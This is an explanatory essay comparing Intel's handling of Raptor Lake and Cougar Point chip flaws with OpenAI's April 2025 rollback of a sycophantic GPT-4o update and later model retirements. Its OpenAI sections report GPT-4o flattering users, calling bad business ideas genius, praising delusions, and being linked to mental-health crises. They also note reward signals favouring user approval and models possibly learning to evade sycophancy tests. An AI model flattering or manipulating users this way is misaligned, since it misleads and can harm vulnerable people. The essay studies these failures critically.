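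Intel replaced the Cougar Point chips even though a warranty would have suited this flaw better than most. Owners could easily recognize a failure and claim for it. Todd Swank, who worked for a company that built computers, told CRN that a drive that suddenly stops working is an obvious failure, whereas a Pentium could spoil someone's data without their knowledge.

### How excess voltage damaged Raptor Lake

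Raptor Lake is the code name for Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors, which it began selling in late 2022. By the summer of 2024, owners were complaining of frequent crashes, and game developers had publicly reported the same problem. Intel acknowledged a fault in July.

On 25 September, Intel published its diagnosis in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, written by its employee Hannaford. Intel calls the problem "Vmin shift". Vmin is the lowest voltage at which a circuit works reliably at a given speed, and it can rise as the circuit ages. Once it rises above the voltage the processor normally receives, the computer becomes unstable.

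The weak point was again a clock tree, this time inside the processor's cores, which run programs. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit and changed the clock's duty cycle, the share of each cycle during which the signal is on. Other circuits depend on that timing, so if it drifts too far, they may not finish their work before the next step begins.

In 2024, Intel identified four situations that could cause the damage. In May 2025, it released a patch for another, rarer one.

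| What raised the stress on the chip | Intel's remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboards exceeded Intel's guidance on power | Intel's default settings |
| Microcode let the top i9 models keep running at higher speeds when hot | Update 0x125, June 2024 |
| Microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long | Update 0x129, August 2024 |
| Microcode and BIOS code requested high voltages when the processor was idle or lightly loaded | Update 0x12B, September 2024, which also contained the two earlier updates |
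| The computer ran light work for several days without a break | Update 0x12F, May 2025 |

Intel had used microcode to repair chips without replacing them, but in Raptor Lake microcode was one of the causes of the damage. This also made the problem easier to address, because new microcode could reduce the voltage that the processor requested. A microcode update could not have changed the voltage on Cougar Point's transistor.

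### What the updates could and could not do

An update changes how much voltage the processor requests from then on, but it does not reverse earlier changes in the transistors. A damaged clock tree needs more voltage than it used to, so requesting less will not make it reliable again. HotHardware's *Intel Extends Warranty For 13th/14th Gen CPUs As Stability Issues Linger* warned in August 2024 that crashes were probably a sign of permanent damage.

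The updates therefore had to reach owners before their chips were damaged, but they arrived more slowly than the patches for Meltdown. Owners had to install 0x12B as part of a new BIOS from their motherboard or computer manufacturer. Hannaford expected distribution to take several weeks and suggested that owners check the manufacturer's website. Owners who did not follow technology news, and whose computers seemed to be working, had little reason to check.

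Owners who installed each update promptly were also exposed until the next one. After the release of 0x12F, TechSpot advised people who did not have it yet not to leave their computers running for days at a time. Klotz, in *Raptor Lake instability saga continues as Intel releases 0x12F update*, described the fault that 0x12F addressed as limited and wrote that 0x12B had already dealt with most of the instability.

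Intel said that any effect of the 0x12B update on speed was within the normal variation between test runs. It tested an i9-14900K in several standard tests and games, but compared 0x12B with update 0x125 rather than the original microcode, so the comparison could not detect any slowdown caused by 0x125 itself. Owners who later sued Intel cited technology websites that had measured larger slowdowns from 0x12B. According to TechSpot, Intel admitted that 0x12B might slightly slow a few programs.

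### A longer warranty instead of a recall

In August 2024, Intel added two years to the three-year warranty on boxed Raptor Lake processors, which people buy separately and install themselves. TechSpot expected the oldest of these warranties to last until late 2027 or early 2028. Intel told people who had bought a complete computer to contact its manufacturer. Intel still refused to issue a recall.

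There was a good technical case for this. Once the updates existed, exchanging a healthy processor would have achieved little, because it would have been in much the same position as its replacement once both had the new microcode. Before the updates existed, the replacement could have been damaged too. One owner commented under Hannaford's post that they had replaced an i9-14900K in January 2024, before any of the fixes, and that the new processor had also become unstable.

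The case depends on telling healthy chips from damaged ones, which is difficult early on. A processor may have lost much of its safety margin without having crashed yet. Its owner has a chip with a shorter remaining life than a new one, but no failure to show Intel. The longer warranty partly solves this, since the owner can claim if the chip fails within five years. But it doesn't cover a processor that fails in its sixth year because of damage in its first, and it may not restore the resale price of a chip that buyers distrust.

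### Who has to find the damage

Under a warranty extension, the owner has to notice that something is wrong and find out that the processor is the cause. Intel's first Pentium policy put a similar burden on owners, who had to call and persuade an engineer that they needed a new chip. CRN compared that policy to making drivers crash their cars before the manufacturer would recall them. The comparison was a little unfair to Intel, which also replaced chips for people whose work merely made an error likely, but it accurately describes a warranty, which covers a chip only after it fails.

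A crash is easier to notice than a wrong digit in a quotient, but its cause can be hard to find, because software, memory, a graphics card or a power supply can also make a computer unstable. Even a professional tester may have trouble proving that the processor is at fault. According to CRN, the hardware reviewer Thomas Pabst found in 2000 that Intel's new 1.13 GHz Pentium III was unstable. Intel blamed his motherboards and cooling system, and took weeks to admit that he was right.

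The amended complaint in *In re Intel Raptor Lake Processor Litigation* (2025), a class action in Delaware, gives an idea of the work involved for an ordinary owner. Brian and Shirley Cady allege that Brian spent dozens of hours testing the parts of their computer and updating its BIOS. Requesting a new processor then took far less effort. Intel approved the request in five days, though the replacement had not arrived when they filed the complaint nine days later.

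Other owners replied to Hannaford's post with accounts of similar searches. One reinstalled the operating system and bought a new drive before suspecting the processor, but then found exchanging it simple and quick. Another ran Intel's diagnostic program, which passed the processor. The owner then tested each of the 24 cores separately with a different program, and reported that one made a gross calculation error within 11 seconds. A third said Intel had rejected their claim. Nobody has verified these accounts, and satisfied owners seldom visit a support forum, so we can't tell from them how often claims went badly. But if the report of the calculation error is accurate, a worn Raptor Lake processor could also produce wrong results without crashing.

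The burden of detection affects the maker's costs as well:

> Cost of extending a warranty = units in use × share that fail in the added period × share of those owners who claim × cost per unit

Suppose one million chips are in use, 5 percent fail during the added years, and each exchange costs $300. The maker pays $15 million if every affected owner claims. If half of them blame their software or buy a new computer instead, it pays $7.5 million, and those 25,000 owners bear the rest of the loss. A maker saves money in the short run when its customers misdiagnose the fault. It can correct for this by supplying a test that reliably finds damaged chips, or by accepting claims without much argument.

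The warranty was still fairer than the 1994 policy in one respect. Intel did not have to judge whose work was important enough to deserve a reliable processor, so an owner who used the computer only for games had the same right to an exchange as an engineer.

### How many chips failed

For Cougar Point, Intel published both an expected failure rate and its budget, so anyone could divide one by the other. Intel gave no expected failure rate for Raptor Lake, either in Hannaford's diagnosis or in the statement announcing the longer warranty. It said only that not every vulnerable chip would have the problem.

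Evidence from outside Intel does not show what share of the processors failed. Klotz wrote in May 2025 that reports of instability were at an all-time low, but gave no count. Forum posts describe failures without showing how many processors were working normally. Return rates would also be hard to interpret, because owners of complete computers made their claims to the computer manufacturers, and some damaged processors were never returned.

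Intel found in late 2022 that some of these processors also had a separate manufacturing fault, oxidation in the tiny vertical connections between their layers of wiring. It called the problem minor and said it had removed the affected chips from its supply chain by early 2024. An owner whose computer crashed in 2023 could not easily tell which fault had caused the crash.

The number of processors in use is also uncertain. The Delaware complaint alleges that there were "hundreds of thousands" in the United States and lists recommended prices from about $295 to $676. If there were 900,000, and each cost Intel the full $676 to replace, a U.S. recall would have cost about $608 million, less than the budget for Cougar Point. On those numbers, expense alone would not explain why Intel refused. But the plaintiffs' figure covers only the United States and may be a minimum, and Intel had been selling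 the processors worldwide for nearly two years.

Knowing the failure rate would settle much of the argument about the warranty. If 1 percent of the processors wore out, replacing all of them would have meant discarding 99 good chips for every bad one. If 30 percent did, leaving owners to find the damage themselves would be much harder to defend. Intel was in the best position to estimate the rate, but its customers had to accept the warranty without seeing an estimate.

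### The lawsuits

The first two suits were filed on 5 November 2024 in California and 15 November in Delaware, less than two months after Intel's diagnosis. The California case, tracked in Law360's *Vanvalkenburgh v. Intel Corporation* (2024), accuses Intel of promoting the speed of processors it knew were defective. The plaintiff wanted damages for buyers nationwide, although Intel was already offering replacements. Shilov, in *Intel slapped with class action lawsuit for Raptor Lake CPU instability issues*, inferred that the plaintiff considered a new processor inadequate.

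The Delaware suit, first reported in Bloomberg Law's *Intel Sued Over Processors That Allegedly Freeze, Crash* (2024), became the consolidated case that the Cadys joined. Its plaintiffs allege that Intel had known of chronic instability since at least late 2022 and was still supplying processors without an effective fix in September 2024. They object that Intel made no direct offer to people who had bought complete computers, and that the computer manufacturers might refuse to pay for Intel's mistake. They also say that owners of processors that still worked properly had to accept a slower chip or risk permanent damage.

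The complaint twice calls the processors defective in their "central function". The suits over Meltdown, Spectre and Downfall failed largely on that point, because judges found that a chip with a security flaw still did its basic job. A processor that freezes the computer during routine work does not, so these plaintiffs have a much stronger argument. Their argument is weaker for chips that are only slower, since the judge in the Downfall case declined to treat a patch that slows the chip as a defect in its own right. California's central-function test may not govern every claim, because Intel's warranty specifies Delaware law for people who bought boxed processors.

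It is unclear how the courts will rule. In March 2026, Law360's page on the California case listed no news coverage after the original filing, though the case may have progressed without being reported.

### Why the two decisions differed

The table sets out the main differences between the cases.

| | Cougar Point | Raptor Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Time on sale before Intel announced the flaw | Three weeks | More than a year and a half |
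| Units | About 8 million shipped, few of them with consumers | No published total; hundreds of thousands in the US, according to plaintiffs |
| Remedy for chips in use | None, except to avoid four of the six ports | Microcode that protects undamaged chips |
| Signs of damage | A drive disappears from one of four known ports | Crashes with many possible causes |
| Who had to act | Intel and computer makers, then the few owners affected | Motherboard makers, then every owner |

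The timing of each discovery mattered at least as much to Intel's response as whether it could fix the flaw with software. Intel could send out new microcode for Raptor Lake but had no such fix for Cougar Point. If the faulty port circuit in Cougar Point had come to light after a year and a half, the chips would have been soldered into computers all over the world. Even without a software fix, Intel would have had a strong reason to pay for the failures as they occurred, because only about 5 percent of systems were likely to fail in three years. If Intel had caught the Raptor Lake problem within three weeks, it could have held back sales until the microcode was ready, and few processors would have had time to wear.

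How easily owners could identify the damage appears to have had little influence on Intel's choice of remedy. A warranty works best when failures are obvious, yet Intel replaced Cougar Point, whose failures were obvious, and extended the warranty on Raptor Lake, whose failures were not. This is what one would expect if Intel based its decisions on the cost and practicality of an exchange, because the time owners spend looking for a fault is not an expense for Intel.

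Computer makers also had less reason to want new chips quickly in 2024 than in January 2011, when they had a launch to protect and warehouses of unsold machines. By 2024 most of the Raptor Lake computers had already been sold, and a manufacturer that stayed quiet might never hear from some of the owners. So people who bought the processor inside a complete computer had less protection than those who bought it in a box, even though the damage was the same.

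## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April that made the model much more sycophantic, and announced four days later that it had rolled the update back. By contrast, the first owners of Raptor Lake processors waited almost two years for Intel to explain why their computers crashed.

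In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, OpenAI briefly blamed the episode on its reliance on short-term feedback from users. On 2 May it gave a much fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a blog post with the same title, the software developer Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

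### How training rewards a reply

OpenAI makes an update in three stages. It starts with a base model that has learned to predict text. It then trains the model to imitate ideal replies written by people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

The score combines several reward signals, each a separate score that training pushes the model to raise. One signal may reflect whether a reply is correct, another whether users like it, and a third whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company also has to decide how much each signal counts.

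OpenAI did not publish its formula, but a simplified one with two signals shows why that decision matters:

> Total score = (1 − s) × main signal + s × user feedback

Here s is the share of the total that depends on user feedback. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. A frank reply would score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering reply would score 0.5 and 0.9. If s is 0.2, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.58. If s is 0.5, the flattering reply does, 0.70 to 0.60. They tie when s is 0.375, so a moderate change in the mix can reverse which reply training encourages, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

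According to OpenAI, the April update combined several changes that had been developed separately and had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a general effect.

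OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time to test them, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

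The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. The earlier prompt apparently included an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe". Willison believed OpenAI had removed this instruction as part of the fix, though the company had not confirmed it. But OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and still rolled the model back on Monday, which suggests that the prompt was not the main problem.

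### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI put each update through several checks, and none of those it used in April measured sycophancy.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also replies about subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
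| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to staff who talked to it at length | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions this way. Four employees told them that users preferred the replies from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success for the team that ran ChatGPT.

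This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them. Flattery that raised the training score would tend to raise the test score too. The Pentium's built-in test had a similar weakness, since it could only confirm that the division table held the values Intel had intended.

Later research supports the idea that people can like a sycophantic model. In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes excitement about people's views, which they seemed to welcome, from excessive deference and flattery, which put them off. A simple rating mixes the two. A tester who tried HH briefly might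 have noticed mostly the excitement.

The expert testers came closest to catching the flaw. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found HH too eager to continue conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

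Both accounts may be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it as a finding of the formal test. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the company had more reason to look for the flaw than the phrase "slightly off" suggests.

OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experts, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since a company that held back every update some employee disliked would release very little. But OpenAI could easily have checked the experts' impression by giving the model a few hundred bad ideas and counting how often it praised them.

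Tests for sycophancy already existed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work that automatically generated test questions and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the update clearly contradicted the Model Spec, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI should definitely have had tests for it, but also asked what those tests would have shown.

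### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better problem-solving in science and maths, changes to when ChatGPT saves memories, and "subtle changes" to its replies. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on social media that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

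Users complained almost at once and posted screenshots of the flattery. VentureBeat (2025) describes a user who asked about selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

These examples show how bad the replies could be, but not how often such replies occurred or whether anyone acted on them. The second user was testing the model, and people tend to share the most absurd screenshots. OpenAI nevertheless took the matter seriously, writing that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

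OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. This mitigation reached every user without a new model.

OpenAI started the rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning and that Altman expected paying users to have it later that day. OpenAI published its first report on Tuesday and its second on Friday.

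The prompt change gave users some relief while OpenAI prepared the rollback, but it was not a good permanent fix. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

### Why this replacement was cheap

OpenAI faced almost none of the costs that Intel did in 1994, because it controlled every copy of the update and already had a finished replacement, the version most people had been using a week earlier.

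OpenAI restored the earlier version for all users automatically, including those who had never noticed the flattery, whereas Pentium owners had to ask for a new chip. This was affordable only because each switch cost almost nothing. At one dollar for each of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users, the rollback would have cost more than Intel's entire charge of $475 million.

The rollback was also easier because the update was only a few days old, so few people could have come to depend on it. OpenAI had released it only in ChatGPT and not yet to outside developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), so other companies had not built products on it.

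Some costs remained:

- **Conversations that had already taken place.** A rollback changes future replies but can't take back advice that someone has already received. In neither report did OpenAI mention contacting people who might have received harmful replies.
- **Lost improvements.** Users lost the gains in science and maths and the changes to memory. OpenAI also lost the work that had gone into combining them, at least until it could retrain the model.
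- **Disruption.** Staff had to investigate the update and move hundreds of millions of people to another version. Some users had liked the livelier personality, according to Jang, and found it useful for brainstorming and design.

The harm to users is the hardest to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025 and found that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied in April, about 350,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have shown such signs. Most of them may have had no harmful conversation during those four days, and the rate comes from a later period with a different model. But the estimate shows that even a short release could reach many people for whom uncritical agreement was dangerous.

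Any damage to OpenAI's business was hard to see. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by the autumn. Like Intel's record sales after the Pentium affair, that figure doesn't show that the episode did the company no harm, because usage was already growing quickly.

### Whether the rollback removed the flaw

On 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). So he was criticizing at least one update besides the one OpenAI then rolled back.

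According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. The rollback therefore removed only the sycophancy that HH had added.

OpenAI had older versions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* records that the company still offered developers an unchanging version of GPT-4o from November 2024 long after these events. That version may or may not have been less sycophantic, and users would have lost five months of improvements if OpenAI had gone back to it. But since OpenAI could choose among several versions, in choosing GG it decided how much sycophancy to accept in return for better performance.

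Other evidence suggests that the problem was older than HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters say the chatbot continued to validate some users through the spring and summer, well after the rollback. These cases can't show that the model caused a crisis, or how common crises were, but most could hardly have depended on a version that was in service for four days.

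After the rollback, a CNN journalist asked ChatGPT whether they were a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT offered to discuss the idea as a metaphor and said no evidence supported a literal reading. This answer was more sensible than many in the April screenshots, but one answer is weak evidence of how a model generally behaves.

OpenAI published its own measurements of sycophancy in August 2025 in the *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's tests and risks released alongside the model. OpenAI gave several models the same set of messages, which resembled real conversations and could provoke a sycophantic reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower version, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040.

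In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common with the fast version of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75 percent less common for paying users. The improvement came from retraining, and GPT-5 was released a little over three months after the rollback. Until then, people used a model that scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

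The scores need some caution because OpenAI had used a similar sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so it was again testing for something close to what it had trained the model to do. A model can learn to avoid the kinds of flattery that a test detects and keep the others. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote after the rollback that people had noticed GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that future models would be harder to catch. The results on real conversations make the improvement more believable, although they too rely on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy.

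OpenAI published no comparable score for HH or GG in its two reports, so it is impossible to say how much of HH's sycophancy the rollback removed.

### Sycophancy in other models

Later studies show that sycophancy is common in models from many developers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. They did this even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes an earlier test on medical and mathematical questions, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of cases. In 14.7 percent of cases, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

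*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date. Every model gave more arguments for the user's position than against it and, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy had risen only slightly, and the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). The study's baseline was an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and 64.8 percent of the other models were less sycophantic. These results suggest that the industry as a whole had not made progress, but they do not contradict OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, because averaging an older and a newer OpenAI model hides the difference between them.

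A developer's models can also get worse from one version to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models, using 2,340 to 3,265 replies from each.

| Generation | Mean sycophancy score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.40–1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 1.79–1.87 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 1.45–1.52 |

Sycophancy rose in the second generation and fell back in the third, which did not differ significantly from the first. The increase was small overall and concentrated in certain models and types of question. The pattern resembles what happened at OpenAI in one respect, which is that a later correction returned sycophancy roughly to its earlier level.

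Anthropic has reported a small drop in sycophancy between two of its own models. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60, in about 4,000 automated tests of each (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026). Anthropic ran the tests itself and reported the figures without margins of error.

These scores aren't comparable across studies because each study counts something different. Anthropic's audit checks for unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology, whereas the test on medical and mathematical questions checks for changed answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that researchers measured sycophancy in five main ways. They also objected that researchers were not checking whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

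*The Social Sycophancy Scale* partly answers this objection. Its questions come from three studies in which people judged conversations about personal and moral topics. In a fourth study, three AI models used the same scale and reliably told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. Models could therefore check thousands of conversations cheaply, though telling two extremes apart is easier than noticing that an update feels "slightly off".

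### Effects on users

Sycophancy may harm users as well as annoy them, so leaving some of it in a model may be more than a matter of taste. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

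*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarizes other experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found a limit to these effects. The researchers made chatbots more sycophantic than any ordinary model, but these did not push participants' choices towards extremes. Both results could be right, because someone can become more confident in an opinion without choosing differently. The experiments also measure short-term effects on typical participants, so they provide little evidence about a vulnerable person who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. *From Preference Data to Personalization* mentions an analysis that found many sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. But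 a study of people who were already harmed can't show whether the messages caused the harm.

The remaining harm from sycophancy is much harder to estimate than that from the Pentium bug because it depends on who is talking to the model, for how long, and about what.

### The release rules OpenAI promised

In its report of 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it approved updates. The most important new rule was that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to:

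- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI expanded its testing. Before releasing GPT-5, it measured sycophancy both offline and in A/B tests. The company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI included tests of mental health and emotional reliance in its standard pre-release review. In August 2026, it published its first separate tests for users under 18.

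It is less clear whether OpenAI continued to report on sycophancy itself. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance, mental health and deception but give no separate sycophancy score. These tests do not fully replace one, because a model could praise a foolish business plan without breaking any rule on mental health. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures in this area showed no improvement and checked only whether the model had violated a policy.

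OpenAI only partly kept its promise about communication. In its June 2025 notes on a new voice mode, it warned that sound quality might occasionally drop and that the model might produce unintended noises. But its notes for five changes to its fast "Instant" models between January and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style, the kind of subtle changes that had gone wrong in April 2025, and list no known limitations.

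On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time in two settings and, by accident, in a third. It restored the third setting on 4 February, and the notes list the January change only under that date. Paying users may therefore have had a weaker product for 25 days without an explanation.

Outsiders can't easily check whether behaviour problems now block releases, because an update that OpenAI stops before launch may never become public. The public evidence is mixed. Five weeks after the promises, OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, that had been in service for less than a week, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in replies flagged for their content. The company was evidently watching its models after release and willing to reverse a change, but its checks before release had again missed a problem.

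In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse on the offline mental health test than the October version of GPT-5. It did better than the August version. A small decline on one test need not justify stopping a launch, and OpenAI did not say in its May promise how large a decline would. In a table that OpenAI later published with GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.832 on a test of mental health conversations. The score rose to 1.000 for GPT-5.2 Instant and then fell slightly to 0.985 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

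The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

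## Removing GPT-4o: the 2025 reversal and the 2026 retirement

Some ChatGPT users liked GPT-4o's warmth and objected when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, in August 2025. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, several families were suing the company over the deaths of relatives who had used it. The chip cases involved no such conflict, because the Pentium's division error gave owners no reason to keep the chip.

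### The removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August as a single system that would pick a suitable model for each request, and removed the menu of older models. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and even existing GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5.

Altman's public question session on Reddit about the GPT-5 launch quickly filled with complaints, according to Ticong (2025) in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August, a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Four days later, every paying customer had GPT-4o in the menu by default, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying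 ChatGPT users*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) reports that free users had only GPT-5.

Users complained about the lack of warning and about GPT-5's personality. Some were used to GPT-4o's tone and could not get it from the new model, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI brings back fan-favorite GPT-4o after a massive user revolt* describes the more practical objection that subscribers had built their professional and creative work around particular models.

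*GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that Altman admitted it was "a mistake" to remove the older models so abruptly. He also wrote that he was uneasy about how attached some people were to a model.

OpenAI could address the complaint about lack of warning by giving more notice next time. The complaint about personality was harder because the warmth people missed was closely tied to the flattery OpenAI had been trying to reduce. Limiting GPT-4o to paying customers exposed fewer people to it, but a subscription fee doesn't screen out vulnerable users, and if anything, the people most attached to the model had the strongest reason to pay.

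### The retirement in February 2026

On 12 August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It also retired GPT-4.1, two smaller models and the original GPT-5 that day.

OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice before retiring GPT-4o in 2026. It gave longer notice for other models, including o3 and GPT-4.5, which had limited use and which it retired later that year. The dates for those two come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026).

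| Model | Who lost it | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Developers | 16 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT users | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT users | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could use GPT-4o a little longer, until 3 April, in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task.

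OpenAI said that nothing would change for the time being in its API, the service that lets other companies' software send requests to its models. But it had already told developers that API access to chatgpt-4o-latest, a version for text chat only, would end on 16 February, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025) reported. Other versions of GPT-4o remained. In a later email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice* (2026), OpenAI set 23 July as the shutdown date for several specialized versions, including those for audio and web search.

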